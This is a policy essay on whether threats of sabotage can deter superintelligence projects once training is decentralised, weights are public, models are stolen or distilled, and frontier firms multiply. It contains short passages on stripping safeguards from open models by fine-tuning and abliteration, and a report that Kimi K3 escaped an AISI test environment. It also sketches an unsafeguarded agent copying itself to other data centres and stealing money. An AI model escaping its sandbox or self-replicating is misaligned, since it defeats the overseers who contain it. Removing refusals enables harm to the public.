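Jason Ross Arnold, the political scientist who argued in AI Frontiers that superintelligence deterrence has an "observability problem", doubts both parts of the timing condition. He expects progress to come in bursts, so a laboratory might achieve a breakthrough and deploy it before rivals clearly understood what was happening. A government with worrying but incomplete information would then have to choose between waiting for more and attacking immediately. Both sides would have a reason to strike first, because each would know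 that the other faced this choice.

Arnold also expects the number of laboratories to overstretch intelligence services. He counts at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States, and several more in allied European countries. A stricter definition of the frontier would yield only three to five firms, but a cautious rival might want to watch the laboratories behind the leaders too. Many of the laboratories he counts work at more than one site.

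Arnold thinks detection is easier for China than for the United States at the moment because security at American laboratories is so lax. American analysts can study the open models that Chinese firms release, but they have more trouble getting inside the firms, which have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Either government could also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is. Washington and Beijing might therefore need very different amounts of time to detect the same kind of breach.

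MAIM's proponents expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs less centralisation or less compute. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet, and may not exist until after a project has passed the critical thresholds. He wants intelligence services to monitor talent, energy, new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, as well as chips and data centres. That would reduce the risk of missing a breakthrough, but each extra indicator would add to the work of reviewing every developer.

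### One owner with many sites, or many owners

Arnold writes that development will be decentralised, by which he means both that there will be many laboratories and that each will have many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) more usefully distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation trains a model across several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many independent owners contribute machines and no central body coordinates them. Both rely on the same technical advances, but they pose different problems for anyone trying to detect or stop a project.

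Leading companies already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart the sites were. Companies do this mainly because a single site can't get enough electricity. The sites need fast connections, and Microsoft had signed fibre-optic deals worth more than $10 billion to link its data centres, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer. A rival watching such a project has more buildings to find but is still dealing with one company and, usually, one home state.

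Start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research are developing decentralised training to pool enough computing power to compete with the large companies. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. In a fully decentralised system, the machines would divide the work among themselves and use cryptographic proofs to check each other's contributions. No training system was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, but some developers had made it a goal.

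### How low-communication training works

Developers often split up training by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different portion of the data. After every batch, the groups exchange updates so their copies stay identical. Very fast cables make this practical inside a data centre.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes DeepSeek-V3 as an example. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If each takes 32 bits, and a home connection carries 60 million bits a second, sending and receiving one update takes

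2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. Training the model took roughly 235,000 updates, so communication alone would last about 5,000 years.

A method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces how often the sites have to communicate. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy independently, for up to 500 steps.
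3. The sites share the total change that each has made, and combine these changes into a single update.
4. Every site applies the update and begins the next round.

One exchange replaces up to 500, so the method needs up to 500 times less bandwidth. That would cut the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to ten, which is still far too long. Developers can save more time by sending less precise numbers, sending only the most important changes, or continuing to compute while data is in transit. Epoch AI thinks combining these methods would probably make frontier-scale training over the internet technically possible, but nobody has tested many of them together or on such a large model.

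The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of participating sites or computers, known as nodes. With eight nodes, a developer needs about 1.5 times as much compute to match the performance of a single node. Suppose the penalty grows as a power of the number of nodes, n^a. The result for eight nodes then gives

a = ln 1.5 / ln 8 ≈ 0.195

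and for 10,000 nodes the penalty is 10,000^0.195, or about 6. Epoch AI gives the same figure and calls it naive, since it extends a result for eight nodes to more than a thousand times as many.

On the same assumption, a company with ten large sites would need about 1.6 times as much compute, and could avoid much of the increase by linking the sites with fast cables. A network of 10,000 nodes would need about 870,000 H100 chips for a run on the scale of Grok 4, which takes roughly 145,000 for 100 days in a single data centre. Each node would have to supply the equivalent of 87 H100s, far more than a hobbyist with a gaming computer could offer.

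### How far decentralised runs are from the frontier

By the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs to train a model from scratch had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took more than 800 times as many operations as the largest of these runs. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained this way, would score about 98 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Templar, the largest active network that Epoch found, had about one three-hundredth of the training capacity of a frontier data centre.

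Decentralised training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks can find enough machines to train a frontier model. It compares them with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, that network could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network is a more generous comparison, since its equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre that could train a frontier model. To grow that large, a training network would probably have to pay its contributors,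 because Bitcoin miners earn money from their machines. Epoch concludes that decentralised training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, but it does not expect it to trail far behind.

Reinforcement learning could narrow the gap. In this later stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model. Separate machines can produce the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter less. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they caution that decentralisation may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect then trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, on centralised hardware.

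The figures for training may also understate how widely a developer could spread an intelligence recursion. Much of a recursion's computing would go to running AI systems that do research, and to their experiments. Some of that work might need little communication between sites, although nobody has shown that a recursion could run this way.

### What dispersal weakens

Kryś and colleagues identify three things that governments could lose. The first is easy detection, which depends on training happening in a few huge data centres with a few owners. Distributed training spreads the work over more buildings, and decentralised training also spreads it among more owners.

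Compute thresholds would also become less reliable. Several laws and proposals impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a certain number of operations, because computing power is a rough guide to a model's capability. If a developer divides its work among several cloud companies, each may see too little of it to recognise that the whole run exceeds the threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

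Governments could also lose the ability to shut a project down. They can order a company to stop, or can cut the power to its data centre, but a fully decentralised network would have no operator to order, and the other machines could keep running if some dropped out. That would be a serious problem for deterrence, because a threat has to influence someone who can call off the project. If the machines belonged to thousands of people in dozens of countries, a rival would not know whom to threaten, and no single host state could stop the project.

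No frontier-scale project yet presents all these difficulties. Distributed training can reach the frontier but leaves one company in charge, while decentralised training has no clear owner but is still far behind. Kryś and colleagues also stress that low-communication methods do not reduce the total compute that training requires. The largest companies can adopt the same methods and will still benefit from more chips, so export controls remain useful.

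Rahman (2026) warns in the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could use dispersed training to get round rules designed for large clusters, and that regulators therefore need to plan for it.

### Tracing chips, customers and staff

Rahman's countermeasures include whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of clusters. Some of these can reveal a dispersed project before anyone has found all its buildings.

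Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on AI computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They reach this conclusion despite deliberately assuming that decentralised training will work with almost no loss of efficiency, so inspectors will have to check small data centres as well as large ones. Their approach requires special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility that can check the results without exposing secrets.

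Harack and colleagues do not think states could detect a project spread over many sites today, or that spying could replace cooperation. Satellites can show that a rival has built a data centre, but one state cannot reliably learn from outside what another state's chips are computing. This is true even of a single large site, and when the computing is spread out, rivals must also find the other sites.

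A chip registry would help rivals find a project's sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch traced 78% of the chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house them for only 15% of the chips. It was looking only for large facilities, so a more thorough search would find more. Still, the figures suggest that investigators should start by asking the owners where their chips are.

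New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A registry could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work in principle even if dangerous projects came to need far fewer chips, although small thefts in transit would then matter more.

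Chips already in use are harder to trace. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, but are less reliable for smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above that size worldwide. One team spending two weeks at each would need 19 years to visit them all, so inspectors would have to use other records to choose where to go. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining images with sources such as building permits and company publications, because neither is enough alone.

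If governments cooperated fully, they might be able to trace nearly all AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China jointly search for existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help them find the rest. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario, estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of the 20.2 million chips, leaving about 300,000 missing. If the missing chips were comparable to H100s, there would be roughly twice as many as in the Grok 4 example. They would be dangerous mainly if one organisation held a large share of them, and even then it would have far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google uses today. The group acknowledges in *additional research for plan a* that its estimates for covert projects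 are substantially uncertain.

Cloud companies are another good source of information because they know who rents their chips and record how much computing and network traffic each customer uses. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, told Transformer that governments could have these companies share information, which would reveal a customer that had split its work among them. Kryś and colleagues agree that sharing is important but think work on customer checks is moving too slowly.

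Proposals for international agreements often neglect financial and cloud-customer records. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that seven include on-site inspectors, but only two require cloud companies to check their customers and only two use financial intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends financial intelligence for detecting chip rentals and hiring by secret projects. Rental contracts and payments may exist before training starts, so these records could reveal a project sooner than an inspection that begins only after somebody becomes suspicious.

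Once inspectors know where the chips are, dispersal is less of an obstacle. They can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared training job to check that the developer described it honestly. Koopmanschap and Barten note that these methods monitor each chip individually, so they also work at small sites, but the cost rises as more developers become capable of breaking the rules.

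Finally, rivals could learn about a project from the people who work on it or supply it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists researchers, data centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers among those who might know about one. It describes whistleblowers as especially valuable to foreign inspectors, who could not otherwise get this information. Suppose 500 people know enough to expose a project, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 92%, compared with 22% if only 50 people know. Even with 500 people, the average wait for the first report is almost five months, which may be too long for a fast breakout. Secure, anonymous reporting channels could shorten this wait.

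### Whether deterrence can do more than delay

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that deterrence will probably slow AI development but not stop it permanently. Attacks on data centres do not prevent researchers from finding better algorithms or manufacturers from improving chips. As these gains accumulate and distributed training improves, developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without large data centres. A regime that detects only large projects would then miss some of the dangerous ones.

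Heim and Pilz are much less concerned about the near term. They argue that a government could monitor the chip purchases of the dozen or so companies that own enough hardware for a frontier model. Smaller data centres are still expensive and conspicuous, and connecting them over long distances requires large construction projects. They also expect future frontier models to need much more compute, so the chips for each model would be harder to gather and easier to track.

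Their argument is stronger for a bid for dominance than for a danger that appears at a fixed level of capability, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level keeps falling. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for existing hidden chips to fail first as that requirement falls, and monitoring of known chips to keep working longer. Governments that want a chip registry therefore have a reason to start one while a dangerous project still needs many chips.

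Delay may be enough for MAIM's supporters. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable system with verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also value extra time for safety research and for society to adapt. Delaney notes that the United States might continue under attack by using distributed training or underground data centres, but the move would take time and money and might let China catch up.

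The most dangerous period may come when a rival knows that a project exists but no longer knows where it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that wrongly believes a particular data centre is training its opponent's most advanced system, perhaps because the opponent has started hiding its work. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer seemed likely to succeed, that government might consider firing missiles at the data centre, which would risk nuclear war even though it was the wrong target.

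## What happens to deterrence once a model's weights are public?

A rival that finds a hidden training run can still attack it, but attacking a developer's data centres after it has published a model's weights is too late, because other people have copies. Threats therefore have to work before release, while one company holds the weights and one or two governments have authority over it. How much deterrence is lost after release depends on what people can do with the model, which varies greatly with the number of chips they have.

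### Why nobody can undo a release

A model's weights are a large file, and anyone who downloads it can copy it, share it or store it offline. The developer can attach a licence that forbids some uses but has little chance of enforcing it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes, a use Meta's licence prohibited.

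Most safeguards don't survive release. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this training by editing the weights. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Another, called abliteration, suppresses the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face carries thousands of versions of advanced models without their safeguards, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to test this risk, and decided that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

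Fine-tuning takes very little compute. Training requires about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so fine-tuning it on ten million tokens would take

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about an hour and a half of work for one H100 at the speed assumed earlier for training Grok 4, although a user would need many chips at once to hold the model in memory.

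A model can also become more capable after its release. In February 2025, researchers published a set of only 1,000 worked examples that could teach older open models to reason through problems at length. A government that tested those models at release would have underestimated what they could later do.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, since removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. A determined user could still train the model on the missing material. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, recommends this kind of filtering as cheap and effective but says that no current method eliminates the risk.

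### Making the threat before release

A foreign government that wants to prevent a release could sabotage the model while the company is still training it, or threaten to punish the company for publishing the weights. Sabotage would be pointless after release, but sanctions could still hurt the company because it would still have customers, assets and a need for chips. Since sanctions would not bring the weights back, they are useful only if the company expects them before it publishes and cares more about what it would lose than about what it would gain from the release.

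The government also needs time to judge the model. Some developers, such as Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro, offer a model online before they release its weights, if they release them at all. In the meantime, other governments can test the online version and raise any concerns with the host state. If the weights come out on launch day, outsiders get no warning unless the developer or its government shares test results in advance.

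Threatening firms one by one is unlikely to be enough, because it takes only one release to make a capability public. Even if each of ten firms had a 90% chance of holding back, there would be a 65% chance that at least one published. A host state can reduce this risk by imposing one rule on all its firms. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so Beijing is the most important government for others to persuade.

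### How much compute each danger requires

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) names four Chinese models with at least 2 trillion parameters, one of them Kimi K3. A 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 could just hold the model, and a user would need a few more to run it. Smaller models fit on a single consumer graphics card.

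| Danger | Compute for running | Compute for training | Whom a threat could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by individuals or groups | One graphics card to about 30 H100s | A few chip-hours to remove safeguards | Almost nobody in advance |
| Further development by firms or states | About 30 H100s for each running copy, plus experiments | Hundreds of H100s for months | Firms and states that own or rent the chips, and their suppliers |
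| A bid for dominance | Tens or hundreds of thousands of H100s | At least 145,000 H100s for 100 days, on the scale of Grok 4 | The few leading developers and their host states |

Misuse requires the fewest resources, because one copy of the model can provide the limited number of good answers that someone needs for help with a cyberattack. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. They also report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at AISI, though it did not try to enter other companies' websites.

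The public evidence on biology is thinner. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some leading systems without biological safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology tests. Open models trail the leading ones by months, so some have probably reached similar scores. A high score does not show that a novice could grow and spread a pathogen, which also takes laboratory skill. Still, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models would soon have enough biological ability to do harm.

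Since such people have no project to sabotage and may not fear punishment, governments have to make their attacks less likely to succeed, for example by repairing software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Hendrycks and colleagues would allow the wide release of a technology that favours defenders and restrict one that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI help with biological weapons and with attacks on infrastructure in the second category, partly because operators of power and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years.

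Developers who build on a released model need more hardware, but the release spares them most of the training. The largest Chinese training runs have taken roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk uses. Anyone who downloaded the weights from such a run would avoid training that takes about 5,800 H100s 100 days. Adding a tenth as much training would take 580 H100s for the same period. Companies already build products this way. The maker of the coding tool Cursor based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

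Governments can still limit this kind of development by restricting the supply of chips. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The US Commerce Department tightened controls at one of these chokepoints on 16 November 2026. Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* reports that American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power, with the threshold set at roughly the capacity of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The restrictions also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

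If those chips were comparable to H100s, the rule would catch a developer using 580 of them for 100 days but miss one using 290 for 200 days. It would also not affect someone who needed 30 chips to run a single copy. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to slow a state or company that builds on released weights, but it does almost nothing about misuse.

A bid for dominance needs far more chips. To illustrate an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock. At 25 H100s per copy, they would need 250,000. One set of chips can usually serve many copies at once, so the real requirement might be a tenth of that or less, though the copies would also need chips for their experiments. Even 25,000 is about 75 times the American threshold. Most organisations that could use a released model to seek dominance therefore already own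 or rent huge data centres. Publishing the weights does not change where those data centres are, so sabotaging them remains as practical as before.

### Would openness make rivals less likely to attack?

MAIM is driven by the fear of falling far behind, which should weaken if everyone could download a model nearly as good as the leader's. Wildeford and Delaney make part of this argument when they question whether superintelligence would bring world domination. Capabilities might advance without a sudden jump, as they did from 2022 to 2025, and China could steal a model if its own industry fell behind. In either case the gap would stay small, and China would have less reason to risk a war over it.

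In a reply posted under their article, a commenter who is apparently one of MAIM's proponents accepts that there would be less incentive to attack if the gap were certain to stay small throughout development. But the commenter warns that a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability once a recursion begins. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a recursion might make research ten times faster. At that speed, a leader that began its recursion four months before its rival would make the equivalent of 40 months of progress at today's pace before the rival began.

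Suppose a government will tolerate its developers being up to a year behind the leader, measured at today's pace of progress. If they are already four months behind when the leader's research becomes ten times faster, the gap grows by nine months' worth of progress every month and reaches the limit after about 27 days. If the leader had published everything up to that point and the gap had started at zero, it would reach the limit after about 41 days, only two weeks later. To keep the gap below the limit for longer, the leader would have to continue publishing during recursive self-improvement, when its models would be most valuable and most dangerous.

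Today's open releases have a more limited effect because they come from firms behind the frontier. When Moonshot publishes a model, it helps other developers who are behind and lets American analysts see how far China has got. This may make Washington less likely to attack Chinese projects out of fear, but it does little to reassure Beijing about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models remain closed.

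States with equal access to a model's weights would still be unequal, because a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the quality of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. A government with few chips might still fear a rival using exactly the same model.

Releasing weights also gives models to people whom no threat can deter. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that one person could cause a loss of control by deliberately setting loose a sufficiently capable AI agent without safeguards. The agent might then copy itself to other data centres and steal money to pay for more computing. Early attempts such as ChaosGPT, an agent whose creator told it to cause harm, achieved nothing, but stronger open models would give later attempts a better chance. Releasing every model might therefore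 make the United States and China less likely to attack each other's data centres, but make this kind of disaster more likely. The argument that openness is stabilising is strongest while models are too weak for anyone to do catastrophic damage with them, which is also when a rival has the least reason to attack.

### What Beijing and Washington allow

China has not settled on a policy on open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called both for open-source AI and for AI that stays secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has yet to decide how to balance them. He rejects the common reading that Xi endorsed open releases whatever the risk.

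On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as the largest Chinese runs so far.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
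- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations of qualities such as overall performance, specialised skills, amount of use, safety or training efficiency.

The draft would also ban the export of certain tools that use AI to generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models online. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) notes that the ministry would leave websites, apps and programming interfaces outside the controls.

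The licences may restrict open releases less than these conditions suggest. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion piece in Chinese state media, says open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which are approved as soon as the developer files. The Chinese government would have a record of each release but little time to test the model beforehand. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which ChinaTalk thinks gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

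One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that this includes licensing model weights for use abroad, while the promised concessions for open-source releases have not yet taken effect. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

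Chinese firms have become more careful in the meantime. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, and Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing its weights in August, two months before the government's proposal. Commercial motives may also explain some of this, since a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can host. The changes suggest that Beijing could influence releases quite easily. But none of them followed a public foreign threat, so we can't infer from them whether a foreign threat would lead Beijing to use that influence.

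The US government encourages open weights. In August, the White House gave leading developers its framework for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua (2026), in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, reports that the tests are voluntary and exclude American open-weight models, although the government might review such models later if their capabilities jumped. In November, a White House official described the policy as "strong support", according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had signed a letter with Microsoft and Palantir urging the government to avoid premature restrictions. Anthropic refused to sign it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that sufficiently capable open models could help people make biological weapons from publicly available information.

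Meta still supports open release. Özcan and colleagues noted that in 2025 it published the weights of its most advanced models, the Llama 4 series, without any public assessment against its own safety framework. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and according to press reports that month, Mark Zuckerberg called for the United States to lower barriers to open models.

American officials worry more about models being Chinese than about them being open. Hindustan Times reports that the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and HuffPost reports that two House committee chairs wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using them. Such rules might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but a criminal with a downloaded copy could ignore them. They would also leave Washington badly placed to ask Beijing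 to hold back a dangerous release, because Washington exempts American open models from testing and encourages American firms to publish more.

### Theft and distillation

Capabilities can also spread through theft from developers that never release weights. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal a leading model if it wanted to. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy the 2,000 gigabytes of a 2-trillion-parameter model in under four and a half hours. If the laboratory limited its outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying the model would take more than 18 days, and the laboratory would have a much better chance of noticing.

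Theft between governments differs from public release because it may add only one holder, who has good reason to keep the weights secret. If the victim can establish who stole them, it also has a specific state to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of weights on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert sabotage. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article says theft is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft is safer than sabotage in one respect, since the thief gets an equivalent system without destroying anything. But it leaves two states with a model that one of them may have thought too dangerous to release. If a criminal steals the weights or a spy leaks them online, the effect is the same as public release.

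Distillation means training a model to imitate another model's answers, which the copier collects by sending that model a large number of requests online. The copier never obtains the original weights and may not reproduce every ability, but it can save much of the cost of developing them. In October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. It responded by separating its older models from newer ones and by stopping users from altering the record of a conversation, because altered records could be used to extract the model's reasoning.

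A developer can use distillation to copy a closed model's abilities into a model with public weights. Hindustan Times mentions that the FBI has accused Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, of copying Anthropic's technology. If the accusation is right, keeping Anthropic's weights private did not stop Alibaba from benefiting from Anthropic's work. Deterring the leading American laboratories from releasing weights would therefore not be enough if other developers could copy their models and publish the results.

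The American response shows how hard it is to deter copying with threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. By November, officials had taken no punitive action. They may have lacked proof or wanted to avoid a trade dispute, but a company deciding whether to continue would have seen few consequences so far.

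Distillation also requires access to the model's answers. A laboratory that kept its best system for internal research would give outsiders no answers from it to copy, even if it still sold older models. Followers that rely on distillation could so stay close for years, then fall behind quickly once the leader began secretly using its AI to build better AI. Their governments would have to steal the weights to catch up, or sabotage the leader's project before the gap became too large.

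## Would threats of sabotage still work against many commercial targets?

Three American firms are at the frontier in late 2026, and if an attack holds up the leader, another can take its place. Suppose the second firm is two months behind the first and the third is four months behind. Delaying the leader by six months would set American development back by only two months, because the second firm would have caught up by then. Delaying the top two by six months would set it back by four, and the attacker would have to delay all three to gain the full six. Delaney counts a Chinese attack as successful if it delays American development by at least six months, so an attack on the leading firm alone could fail by his measure even if it went as planned.

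### The precedent of Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which struck Iran's centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010, is the best-known case of a state sabotaging a rival's strategic technology. The 11% figure in MIRI's essay matches the common estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium. Officials in the Obama administration believed the sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, though outside analysts were more sceptical. If the officials were right, a little damage caused a long delay, perhaps because engineers who don't know why machines are failing have to slow down and investigate.

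The centrifuges were also an unusually convenient target for the attackers because they were nearly identical and stood in one plant with one operator. AI hardware varies more, and MIRI points out that different organisations run it. Google, for example, trains models on chips it designs, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's, so an attack that works on one company's machines might not affect another's. MIRI adds that operators who noticed an attack spreading could limit it by simple means, such as turning off the power.

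### What changes on each rung of the ladder

A larger number of firms causes different problems on each rung of MAIM's escalation ladder.

Covert tampering can target only the dangerous project, but the attacker needs separate access to every firm. Suppose a firm takes three weeks to notice the damage, then restores a copy of its model saved just before the attack. The firm loses three weeks, so delaying it by six months would take nine successful attacks, and delaying twelve firms that long would take 108. Tampering might do more harm if it made a firm distrust its own results and recheck months of work, as may have happened in Iran.

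An attacker could gain access to all twelve firms in advance and use it only when one of them crossed the red line. But security teams may find the intrusions before then. If each intrusion had a 10% chance of being discovered each month, only about six of the twelve would remain after half a year.

Overt cyberattacks may reach several firms at once through shared software or cloud services, but they also alert every firm that escapes. Suppose an attacker targets twelve firms in turn, with a 70% chance of success against the first, and each attack alerts the remaining firms and cuts the next attack's chance of success by a fifth. The attacker would disable about three firms on average, compared with eight if the chance stayed at 70%. Attacking all twelve on the same day would avoid this problem, but would give up the gradual escalation that is supposed to let firms and governments back down.

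Covert sabotage of one firm can deter its competitors only if they learn about it. Those that do may stop their dangerous work, but they may instead spend money on better security. The threat is most likely to make firms cautious when better security is expensive or slow to put in place.

Damage from physical strikes takes the longest to repair, since the owner must replace buildings, power equipment and chips. MIRI expects drones and hypersonic missiles to have as much difficulty as cyberattacks reaching enough of the hardware. A strike also leaves the company's knowledge mostly intact. The weights of even a very large model fit on ordinary storage drives, so a company with a copy elsewhere loses time and equipment but not the model.

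The top rung is broader hostilities, in which the attacker threatens the host state's economy or armed forces. This is the easiest threat to extend to a hundred developers, because the number of firms hardly affects its difficulty. It is also the hardest to believe, because a government would have to risk a major war over one company's conduct, which the host state might not even have known about.

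### How much capacity survives an attack

Suppose a developer divides its computing equally among m sites, and an attack disables each site independently with probability q. The chance that the attack disables all of them is

q^m

With q = 70%, an average of 30% of the computing survives, however many sites there are. The number of sites determines how widely the result varies.

| Sites | Chance that nothing survives | Chance that at least a fifth survives | Chance that at least half survives |
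|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% | 16% |
| 10 | 3% | 85% | 15% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 89% | 5% |

Spreading computing across many sites makes a complete halt very unlikely, but it also makes the developer less likely to keep most of its capacity. A project with 20 sites would almost certainly continue, but much more slowly. If progress were proportional to remaining computing capacity, a 100-day training run would take 333 days at 30% capacity.

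Suppose twelve developers have five sites each. Even if an attacker strikes all 60 sites, there is an 88% chance that at least one developer still has three or more left. If any of the twelve could complete a dangerous project alone, the attacker would have to watch the survivors and attack again.

The effect of repeated attacks depends on how quickly the owners can repair the damage. An attacker that hits one site a week with the same 70% chance of success, when each repair takes eight weeks, keeps an average of

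0.7 × 8 = 5.6

sites out of action. That is 47% of the computing if there are 12 sites in all, but only 9% if there are 60. The 100-day run would then take about 188 days or 110 days respectively. If repairs took 40 weeks instead of eight, the attacker would keep 28 of the 60 sites closed, and the loss would be back to 47%. A shortage of replacement chips or transformers could therefore make up for having many more targets to attack.

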